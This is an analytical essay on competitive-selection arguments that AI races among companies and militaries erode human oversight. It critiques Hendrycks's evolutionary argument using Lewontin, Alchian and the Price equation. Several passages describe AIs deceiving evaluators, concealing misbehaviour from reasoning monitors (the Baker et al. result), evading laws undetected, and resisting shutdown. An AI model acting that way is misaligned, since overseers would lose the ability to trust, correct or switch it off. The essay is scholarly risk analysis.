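# Competitive selection arguments about corporate and military AI races

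## What do selection, race and oversight mean in this argument?

According to competitive selection arguments about artificial intelligence, rivalry erodes human control over AI even when nobody wants to give it up. A company that keeps people checking its AI is slower than one that does not, and several writers on AI risk say the same of armies. On this view, the cautious side either loses or abandons its caution to avoid losing.

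The best-known version comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects rivals to outcompete any company or country that resists handing decisions to machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also covers both, arguing that either market competition or an arms race could lead programmers to loosen restraints. It adds that regulation can sometimes control such a race, but that this is much harder beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

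There are two ways to read the argument. On the first, competition works the same way among companies and militaries, so evidence about companies also applies to armies. On the second, military competition is the worst case, because the stakes are higher and no government stands above the competitors, so evidence about companies understates the danger of military competition.

### Lewontin's conditions

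Here, selection pressure means any regular tendency for some variants to spread faster than others because of a trait they have. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. Hendrycks calls these variation, differential fitness and retention. For him, retention requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

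Web browsers, an example Hendrycks uses, meet all three conditions. They vary, as early browsers showed little more than static pages, while Chrome came to offer video, pop-up blocking and extensions. They show retention, since Google builds each version of Chrome on the code of the last. They also show differential fitness, since people install some browsers far more often than others. Internet Explorer became slow and failed on many websites, users left, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. This process involved no genes, and neither people nor browsers had to intend the outcome.

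Fitness here measures only how widely people copy, keep or imitate a variant, not how good it is. Internet Explorer, for example, lasted as long as it did partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it.

Lewontin meant the principles to be this general. He left the mechanism of inheritance open and counted culture as one such mechanism. He did not even require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

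The conditions are general, but they apply to each trait separately. Lewontin wrote in 1985 that any *trait* that meets them "may be expected to evolve" (quoted in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection*). So for selection to reduce oversight, the amount of oversight itself must vary, carry over from one version or year to the next, and affect what spreads. It isn't enough that AI products vary, persist and differ in success.

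The conditions also indicate the direction of change but not its speed. Suppose one office in ten only spot-checks its AI's work, the other nine check every output, and the ratio of the first group to the second grows by 10 percent a year. Spot-checking then reaches half of all offices after about 23 years. If the ratio grows by 50 percent a year, it takes between five and six. These numbers are invented, but the actual rate matters because a weak pressure leaves decades in which a law or a scandal could reverse it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions and point out that these are minimal and can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

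The idea that selection applies to machines is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, and he thought the watch might one day drive the bulkier clock to extinction. Butler expected machines to eventually dominate people, even though people selected the machines by their own judgment.

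### Systems, practices, companies and states

Four things can spread or die out in an AI race: AI systems, which people copy, customise and imitate; practices for using them, such as reading every output before it goes out, or reading one in a hundred; the companies that adopt those practices; and the states whose armed forces adopt them. Writers on the subject often switch between these within a sentence.

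The browser case shows why that is risky. Internet Explorer failed, but Microsoft survived by copying the winner, Chrome, and building a new browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology. Someone who counted only failed companies would have found no selection, and someone who inferred from the product's failure that the firm had failed too would have been wrong. A firm can also fail while its software stays in use under a new owner.

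Selection at two levels can favour opposite outcomes. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones inside the cell, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among whole moulds therefore acts against particles that selection within the cell favours. Similarly, a way of working that reduces oversight might spread from team to team because it saves each team time, yet ruin the firms where it spreads furthest. Competition between firms would then protect oversight.

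The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates two kinds of questions in the philosophy of biology: those about replicators, which are copied, and those about interactors, which interact with their environment as wholes and do well or badly in it. In the race argument, the replicator is usually a practice or a piece of software, and the interactor is a company or an army. A bankruptcy or a lost war therefore affects oversight only by changing what gets copied.

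To extend a selection argument from one level to the next, a writer has to show that the trait determines how the larger body fares. Supervising one AI product may be a small part of a company's costs. An army's rules for approving strikes may matter less to a war than its supply of shells, or they may matter enormously. Lewontin's conditions do not show which is true. In 1970 Lewontin found plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct evidence for it, and he thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely. Evidence is also needed to show whether states disappear, or copy one another, often enough for selection among them to have much effect.

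### Selection and incentive

A population of companies can come to check its AI less through selection or through incentive. Under selection, companies that keep their checks shrink, fail or find no imitators, leaving those that checked less to begin with. This can happen even if no manager changes their mind. Under incentive, a manager foresees that keeping the checks would lead to a loss and drops them to avoid it.

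The economist Armen Alchian drew this distinction in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight they never had. Surviving firms can look well adapted in the same way, when it may be that "the environment has adopted them". Alchian replaced heredity, mutation and natural selection with imitation, innovation and positive profits. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces his preoccupation with uncertainty to his work on systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force largely funded.

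One of Alchian's examples applies almost directly to AI companies. Suppose every businessman, asked about a rise in wages, says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. If we replace labour with human reviewers, sincere promises from every AI executive to keep them would not by themselves stop selection. If the pressure instead works through incentives, the same promises might matter a great deal, because they change what each executive expects of the others.

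Two of Alchian's cautions also apply here. First, a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, so a slow and careful firm is in no danger while its rivals are just as slow. Second, firms can survive by luck, so a careless firm's success is not by itself evidence that carelessness helps. Alchian illustrates this with a coin-tossing model from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair plays until the early winner loses the lead. After ten years of daily play, about a hundred pairs are still going.

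Other work relies only on incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a company that cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The argument holds even if no company fails, as long as each expects that it might.

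There is some experimental evidence on this side. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired players chose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution when the maximum was higher, but players facing 60 and 90 percent chose Unsafe about equally often. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either.

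In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had. The result in the paper's title, that falling behind has the same effect, is less secure because it reached statistical significance only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. The setback in this game fell on the player who took the risk, whereas the race argument is mostly about harm to everyone.

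Fernández Domingos and Han then added selection, using a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. With fairly strong selection, a strategy of always choosing Unsafe prevailed when the private risk was low, but one that starts with Safe and then responds to the opponent's last move prevailed at the highest risk. The model matched the experiment best when selection was very weak and behaviour was noisy.

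Most race arguments use both selection and incentive without distinguishing them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, uses selection when it argues that companies with rigorous safety procedures are slower and may lose out to the rest. It uses incentive when it argues that even companies that want to take more care will probably go along with the pressure in order to survive. Both mechanisms rely on the premise that caution slows developers down, which is often assumed from the start. For example, the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), which covers both private and public developers, assumes that safe participants incur a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones incur no cost and move faster. Anyone applying the model to a real company or army has to check whether that assumption holds there.

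The difference matters because selection and incentive work under different conditions. Selection needs a fair number of competitors, repeated rounds, and real losses or copying, and it can act on people who don't know it is happening. Incentive needs only two competitors and a belief, which can be false. There are only a handful of AI companies or great powers, too few for selection to weed out many losers, so incentive and imitation probably explain most of their racing.

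### Oversight, races and collective action

Oversight means people's practical ability to check, correct, refuse or switch off what an AI system does. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to notice their own tendency to rely on it automatically. The ability has to be practical because a reviewer with a few seconds per decision and no authority to refuse provides no oversight, despite being present.

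Oversight in this sense is narrower than safety. Askell and colleagues write about responsible development, which includes testing a system, assessing its likely social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon it. A company could test a model for a year and then let it run unsupervised, or skip the tests but keep a person who can stop it. Evidence that competition shortens testing is therefore only indirect evidence that it takes people out of decisions.

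An AI race is a rivalry in which companies or states hurry to build or deploy AI because they fear falling behind. Askell and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever is first, and they concede that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI. They also allow for a perpetual race, where the aim is to stay ahead. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, objects to the word "race", arguing that AI competition has no military or economic finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that racing ahead often speeds up rivals. The definition used here still applies, because it requires only that rivals hurry for fear of falling behind.

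Talk of a race is distinct from a race itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) observed that race rhetoric was spreading, sometimes in military contexts and also more broadly, but thought it reflected real shifts in strategy too. Evidence that developers are hurrying also doesn't show that hurrying is wise. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) accepts that developers are going fast but doubts that this is clearly good for them, even selfishly.

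That doubt bears on the last term, "collective action problem", which means a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, everyone would gain if everyone paid a little extra for a cleaner car, but one driver's payment hardly changes the air. If AI developers are in that position, each is right to hurry given what the others will do, and only some arrangement among them can help. If Grace is right, some of them are making a mistake by hurrying, and a developer who saw this could slow down alone.

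Collective action problems are not always bad for outsiders. A price war is one, as Askell and colleagues note, and it benefits customers. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard, above which firms still compete. Regulation and liability depend on a government with authority over the competitors, which companies have and rival states do not.

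## How does "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" argue its case, and where do militaries come in?

Hendrycks's argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to keep AI safe. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions that produce altruism in nature will not hold between AIs and people. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

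Hendrycks writes in the paper that natural selection "may be" dominant, but his lecture slides on the same argument open with the claim that it will be. The difference matters because Lewontin's conditions guarantee only that some selection occurs. Hendrycks accepts this and argues that the strength of selection depends on how fast AIs change, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete. He thinks all three could well be high, which is a forecast about the world that does not follow from evolutionary theory.

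The paper calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Its examples from nature are the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can swallow it, and the lion that kills cubs fathered by a rival. The definition is broad, and often covers AIs that put people out of work, AIs that are generous to other AIs but not to people, and AIs that hide their plans from their overseers. Someone can accept that selection favours AIs that replace workers without accepting that it favours AIs that hide their plans.

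### How AIs could meet the three conditions

On variation, Hendrycks expects many AIs rather than a single all-powerful one. Abilities are growing gradually across many systems, a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than one system alone, and different users want different things. Militaries, for example, want AIs for defence, while companies want them for profit. On retention, developers copy, customise and imitate earlier systems, and even those who train a new model from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before. On fitness, people adopt AIs that are useful or only seem useful. They are also slower to switch off AIs that are built into their daily operations, so more of those AIs survive.

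All this makes it plausible that AIs as a class can evolve. But Hendrycks's appendix adopts a stricter test from Godfrey-Smith for any single trait. The trait must itself help cause the differences in how much information individuals leave behind. Hendrycks would therefore have to show that loose oversight itself helps a system spread, rather than some other feature of loosely overseen systems, such as a low price.

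According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to raise its score on a training objective that developers choose. Pressure from developers and users who discard weaker systems after release could matter more in the future.

Hendrycks argues that developers choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices pass on competitive pressure and do little to resist it. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This makes his first premise much easier to accept, but also less alarming. If training an obedient model because obedience sells counts as natural selection, then natural selection could dominate AI development without doing harm. Even domestication, in which people decide which variants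 reproduce, would often count. The argument then depends mostly on the second premise.

### Weaker side-constraints

Hendrycks links competition to selfishness mainly through a story about the near future. Companies give AIs goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and side-constraints that limit how the AIs may pursue them. A typical side-constraint is "don't break the law", but some less responsible companies substitute "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with the weaker constraint to generally do better because they have more options. They can still obey the law when that helps them, but they can also break it when that is useful and nobody will notice.

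Part of this is simple logic, since adding an option never lowers the value of the best one available. But an agent gains from the extra option only if it judges well when to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach earns a company 100 if it goes unnoticed and costs it 2,000 if it is discovered. The breach then pays on average only when the chance of discovery is below about 5 percent, and an AI that overestimates its own stealth will do worse than one that never attempts a breach.

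The argument that weaker constraints win also assumes that outsiders can't tell how tightly an AI is constrained. If customers, insurers or courts can tell, they may refuse to deal with the less constrained AI, making tighter constraints an advantage. Hendrycks's example of a penalty is a fine that a government imposes on a company, and he does not say what the equivalent would be for an army.

Hendrycks's best real case of successful cheating is Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. The deception worked for a while, though we know about it only because it eventually failed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite some evidence from AI itself, a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure,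 the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and continued it. This supports Hendrycks's argument about tests that penalise only detectable misbehaviour. But the concealment arose during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether buyers end up with more of the models that conceal misbehaviour.

### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Hendrycks also argues from history that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching about 200 million moves a second, using explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing itself. Within two hours it was beating typical human players, and the same program could master other games. Large language models then learned arithmetic and coding from text, though their developers had not planned this.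 They also learned dangerous information, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

Over this period, engineers first wrote rules, then chose by hand which features of the data a program should use, then let programs learn the features, and finally let them learn without human labels. At each step, people understood the programs less and had less control over them. Researchers now talk of "steering" AIs, where they used to say "designing".

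This history is good evidence that developers will give up a property that helps with safety when something else performs better, but weaker evidence that selection favours losing that property. AlphaZero's methods spread because they won games, and their opacity was a side effect. If that is right, a method that performed just as well and was easier to interpret could displace them. Opacity also differs from a lack of oversight, since people running AlphaZero can turn it off even though they can't read its reasoning. The history also includes no military systems, only those from companies and civilian research.

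### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Altruism is common in nature, and Hendrycks examines the main explanations for it. One is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that will probably return the favour, or helps to earn a reputation that brings help from others. He thinks this could work between people and AIs as long as people have something to offer. He expects it to end once AIs are far more capable, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

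Kin selection favours helping relatives because they probably carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but the error doesn't change his conclusion. An AI is, in the relevant sense, closely related to other AIs and barely related to humans, so kin selection would make AIs favour each other.

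Group selection favors cooperation when groups of cooperators outdo groups of cheats. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of people and AIs would lose to a group of only AIs once the people contributed nothing. He also notes that chimpanzees are kind within their own troop but vicious to other troops. He doesn't want to rely on intelligent AIs discovering morality, because that would protect people only if moral truths existed, could be found by reasoning, and were good for humans, and if AIs acted on them. He places more hope in incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions, including a coalition of AIs that restrains any member seeking power.

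An early reader of the paper objected that being selfish is different from being selected. A parent who looks after a child out of concern for the child spreads the parent's own genes, while a babysitter who works only for money helps spread a stranger's. If people prefer to keep and copy AIs that care about human welfare, that trait will spread. An AI could fake caring, but only if it were patient, understood its situation and could deceive, and developers might weed out AIs that fake it before they have all three traits.

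The criticism is fair, because Hendrycks himself uses "selfish" in both senses. He defines selfishness as behaviour, but in the introduction he describes selfish AIs as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives. He does have an answer to the point about faking, which is that if people can't tell a sincere AI from a good fake, they can't select for sincerity, and the fake can exploit openings that a sincere AI would pass up. The size of that advantage again depends on how well people can detect fakes.

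The same reader thought Hendrycks had underrated group selection. Altruists can win if they recognise one another and exclude egoists, and AIs might do this better than animals because they could read each other's source code. An altruistic AI would also take care that any AIs it created shared its goals, so fewer egoists would arise within the group. This may well be right about how AIs would treat each other, but it helps people only if the altruism extends to them, and Hendrycks already counts AIs that are kind only to each other as selfish.

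### The Price equation

To justify taking evolutionary reasoning beyond biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, named after George Price, who developed it in London around 1970. He does not write it out. One way of doing so is:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is the amount of a trait that a variant has, and Z is the average of z across the population, so ΔZ is the change in that average from one round to the next. The variant's fitness is w, and W is the average fitness. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. E is an average over the population, and d is the difference in the trait between a variant and its successors. A trait becomes more common if the variants with more of it spread faster, though changes that occur as variants are passed on can add to or offset this effect. Biologists call the first part selection and the second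 transmission.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that loosely overseen systems make up 10 percent of all AI deployments, and that their number grows by a factor of 1.2 each round while the number of strictly overseen systems stays the same. If every system's successors are overseen as closely as it is, only the covariance part of the Price equation remains, as *The Price Equation Program* sets out.

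Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0, or 1.02, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points, so the loosely overseen share is 11.8 percent after one round. It reaches about 41 percent after ten rounds and about 81 percent after twenty, even though all the strictly overseen systems remain. If there were 90 strictly overseen systems and 10 loosely overseen ones at the start, after twenty rounds there are still 90 strictly overseen systems, but about 383 loosely overseen ones.

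The number of rounds of selection matters as much as the size of the advantage. Hendrycks expects rounds to be short and thinks millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

The transmission part can undo the gains from selection. Suppose that in every round, after accidents or new laws, operators tighten oversight on 15 percent of the successors of loosely overseen systems. Selection still adds 1.8 points in the first round, but transmission takes 1.8 points away, so the share stays at 10 percent. If operators tighten oversight on more than a sixth of these successors each round, the loosely overseen kind gradually dies out, even though it spreads faster the whole time. *Price's equation made clear* stresses that the equation doesn't determine in advance which of the two parts is larger. The equation can therefore support Hendrycks's claim that selection will act on AI,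 but supporting his claim that selection may dominate would take measurements.

The equation has no term for who uses the systems. It applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes before applying it to language change. The loosely overseen systems in the example could be customer-service agents or software that picks targets for drones. If the growth factors were the same in either case, the shares would be too.

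But a customer-service agent would get its growth factor of 1.2 from sales and lower staff costs, over product cycles of a few months. Targeting software would have to get the same factor from procurement decisions, imitation by other armies or success in battle, and years might separate one round from the next. The equation shows that one form of argument fits both settings, but not that their growth factors are similar, so it gives only slight support to the idea that competition works the same way in both.

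### Cowen's demand for a model

An equation that holds for any population does not by itself model a population of AIs. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for an actual model. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and he could not see why Hendrycks found a series of verbal arguments so convincing. Hendrycks had by then put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen wanted to know what could justify announcing such a figure.

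Cowen asked that any model include two assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Some buyers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen did not look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants and doubted that everyone else did. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to results when the employer can't watch the worker closely. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

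On the podcast EconTalk, Cowen made a similar demand of AI-risk writers in general. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* drew attention to a prediction market on whether he would agree by October 2023 that anyone had met this demand.

Hendrycks had partly anticipated the first assumption. An AI that only appears useful also pleases its users, so an AI can please people without serving them. However, he did not estimate how often this happens, and Cowen was right that the conclusion depends on it.

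Two models published in 2026 offer a partial answer. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A designed successor can differ from its parent far more than a mutant animal does, so the transmission part of the Price equation can be large, and average fitness need not rise. Harris shows that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy of itself, which can only produce identical copies. He then supposes that deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness an AI gets from its real ability, in which case selection favours both ability and deception. This is close to what Hendrycks claimed, but with explicit assumptions, and it suggests that allocating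 computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement would be a partial remedy.

Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AIs that help people, even when helping reduces the AIs' own spread, if AIs that share software and hardware are liable to fail together and people then choose to restore the ones that helped. Suppose that a shared failure strikes in one out of ten cycles of training and deployment, and that helping uses up a fifth of an AI's resources. If people restore every helpful AI and no others, then under their formula selection settles on AIs that help half the time. If people restore 80 percent of the helpful AIs and 20 percent of the rest, it settles on AIs that help a fifth of the time. Once AIs' capacity to restore themselves exceeds about 56 percent of people's capacity to restore them, selection favours no helping at all, however accurately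 people choose which AIs to restore. Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

This makes more precise Hendrycks's remark that reciprocity lasts only while people can benefit AIs, and the result is less bleak than his. AIs' dependence on people can protect people for a time, but only if people reward the right systems.

Neither model includes rival companies or armies. Harris treats humans as a single body that sets one rule for allocating resources. Lo and Zhao leave selection through the organisations that build and deploy AI to future work. Cowen had asked specifically for a model of human choices in a decentralised process. Without one, there is no way to compare what a market would select with what a military rivalry would select.

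### Where the militaries appear

In his abstract, Hendrycks says competition among "corporations and militaries" will produce AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, but the paper discusses armies less often than companies. Its central story is about businesses whose AIs write emails, design cars and plan marketing campaigns, and eventually receive bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. States appear only in a few phrases. The competition that drives the handover to AIs may be "economic or national", and "companies and countries" that resist lose out. In the executive summary, the competitors are all businesses, and Hendrycks compares those that resist AI to a clothing firm that insists on using manual looms. The lecture slides don't mention armed forces.

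Hendrycks discusses an AI arms race late in the paper, in a section on what he calls goal subordination. He explains there how an AI with a well-chosen goal may still fail to achieve it, because other agents obstruct it or because many agents' choices add up to an outcome nobody wanted. He offers the arms race as an example of a collective action problem, soon after overfishing, recessions and the nuclear forces that both sides kept on high alert in the Cold War. Commanders might give weapons more autonomy because their enemies were doing so, even if they saw some chance of losing control of them.

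In the commercial story, many firms use many AIs, and selection changes the population as some of those AIs spread and others fade. The arms race is instead a story about incentives, in which a few decision-makers knowingly accept a danger because the alternative looks worse to them. So although Hendrycks claims in the abstract that a single process is at work among companies and armies, he describes selection in detail only for companies. Anyone who wants to apply it to armies has to establish which practices armies copy from one another, how often they do so, and whether those practices decide who wins.

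Hendrycks arranges the paper by mechanism, though, and an arms race is a natural example of a collective action problem, so its placement should not be read as a ranking. The passage also contains some of his gravest language. He observes that those who fight wars often regard them as struggles for existence, and that an AI arms race could result in the destruction of the human race. Readers can cite the abstract to argue that military competition is just another case of the commercial process, or this passage to argue that it is the worst case, and Hendrycks does not choose between these views.

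Figures near the end of "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" suggest one reason why commercial competition might matter more than military competition. The paper puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $93.5 billion in 2021, compared with roughly $1.3 billion a year in AI research by the Pentagon and $1.6 billion by the Chinese military. These totals don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is very wide. If militaries mostly adapt AI that companies have already built, then commercial competition will have shaped those systems before militaries make any decisions about them.

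## Do published lists of AI-race risks keep companies and militaries apart?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside a few months after his paper on natural selection, sorts the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A list of AI risks has to place militaries somewhere, a decision Hendrycks could avoid in the earlier paper, and the *Overview* puts them with companies under AI races. The chapter covers the military race, then the corporate race, and then presents both as one evolutionary process. Whether the two races belong together matters because Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

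### Two races in one chapter

Speed is the main driver of the military race. Modern battlefield sensors collect more information than officers can absorb, so armies use AI to make sense of it. Fighting then gets faster, which leaves people less time to decide and gives commanders another reason to hand decisions over to AI. Seeing the other side get faster is enough to push each army in this direction, even if neither has lost a war.

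Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate this mostly with automation that armed forces or spy agencies have used or wanted. In Libya in March 2020, a drone without human oversight "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces, probably the first use of fully autonomous drones in battle. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system that would detect and block cyberattacks by itself and might one day retaliate the same way. Both examples show some willingness to take people out of decisions, but neither shows that fear of a rival was the reason, as it is in the race argument.

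In their best-known military example, a person was still making the decision. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, to treat the warning as real, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The *Overview* argues that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. That may well be true, but decades of arms racing had not replaced Petrov with a machine, perhaps only because no machine of the time could have done his job. Still, his case is better evidence that human judgement is valuable than that rivalry erodes it.

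The corporate examples come closer to showing that competition causes harm. Ford, losing sales to foreign carmakers, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. Boeing hurried to match a rival Airbus aircraft and introduced an automated flight-control system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, with too little testing and pilot training. Two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and staff training as profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak killed thousands.

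In all three cases, commercial pressure plausibly led to deaths. But Bhopal had more to do with falling profits than with hurrying to be first, and none of the three involved AI in the modern sense. The companies mostly neglected safe design and upkeep, not oversight. Boeing's case is the closest match, because its pilots had to deal with automation that nobody had properly prepared them for. The one example from an AI product is milder. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "A race starts today", and within weeks the company's chatbot was threatening users.

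The corporate half of the chapter therefore has better evidence that pressure leads to shortcuts, while the military half has better evidence of how much harm a shortcut could do. Neither half provides much of the evidence that the other lacks.

This is clearest with the "flash war", in which automated defences set each other off before anyone can step in. The main precedent offered is civilian, the Flash Crash of 2010, when a feedback loop between trading programs amplified ordinary market movements and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The crash shows that automated systems belonging to different organisations can together produce a result nobody wanted, faster than people can react. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen between armies, because trading programs deal with each other all day, while two countries' missile defences would have little to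 respond to until one side fired or seemed to. The market also recovered quickly, and Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a war might not be as easy to recover from.

Using the Flash Crash as evidence about war assumes that markets and armies have something important in common. Someone who thinks war is a special case should therefore be wary of that evidence.

### Two stories with different endings

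Each race comes with a short fictional story. In "Automated Warfare", a new weapon leaves countries less time to respond to an attack, so military leaders reluctantly let AIs control retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war, and they would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One system then detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates, starting a war that ends before anyone understands how it began.

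In "Autonomous Economy", businesses hand their work over to AIs bit by bit, as in Hendrycks's earlier paper. People gradually lose the skills to run things themselves. They also copy the best-performing AIs without noticing that some of them are deceptive or resist being switched off. By the time these AIs do serious harm, nobody can turn them off.

The endings differ in more than speed. As in the earlier paper, selection matters only in the economic story. The war story requires only a faulty machine and leaders who distrust each other. In the economic story, people also have years in which they might notice the problem, but they would have to give up something useful to fix it.

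The *Overview* then describes both races as evolution, but its examples of selection are commercial. Recommendation algorithms that hook users displace those that don't. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later accepted that it also needed to commercialise. The chapter gives no comparable example from an army, so it connects the two races by assuming that what holds for products and companies also holds for states.

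Hendrycks and his co-authors separate companies and militaries again when they propose remedies. For companies, they want regulation that keeps unsafe products off the market. For states, they suggest informal agreements, standards or treaties, preferably with ways to verify and enforce them. They also want nuclear powers to make clear that a human will always decide whether to launch.

### Disasters without a race

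The examples in the chapter on organisational risks make it harder to read the chapter on races as a story about competition. It opens with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded about 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded. Three months later, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at Chernobyl, a state-run nuclear plant under no pressure from international competition. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people.

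Some of these failings look like corporate ones. Maintenance was poor at Sverdlovsk, as it was at Bhopal. NASA prioritized the pace of launches over evidence of a possibly fatal flaw, much as a company might prioritize a release date, even though NASA had no serious rival to beat.

Competition may still make accidents more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3 in 100 hurried projects end in a serious accident, compared with 2 in 100 unhurried ones. Competition would then have a large effect, but ending it would prevent only one in three of the accidents in hurried projects. Estimating how much competition contributes to accidents requires rates like these, which can't be calculated from a handful of famous disasters.

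Three of the six disasters involved companies under commercial pressure (Ford, Boeing and Union Carbide), and the other three involved state-run operations (Challenger, Chernobyl and the Sverdlovsk laboratory). A reader therefore can't tell whether competition made the difference or whether companies and states simply fail in different ways. None of the six is a clear case of an armed force dropping a safeguard to keep up with an enemy. Sverdlovsk comes closest, since Cold War rivalry may help explain why a Soviet military laboratory was handling anthrax at all, but the anthrax escaped because of poor maintenance.

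Aircraft carriers are a military counterexample. The *Overview* lists them, with nuclear reactors and air traffic control, among the hazardous systems that some organisations run without catastrophe. It credits habits such as studying near misses and reporting mistakes openly. Navies compete with each other, so competition evidently doesn't always destroy these habits. But competition can still weaken them. The *Overview* gives the example of a company in an AI race that saves money on information security and then loses a dangerous model to thieves or a leak.

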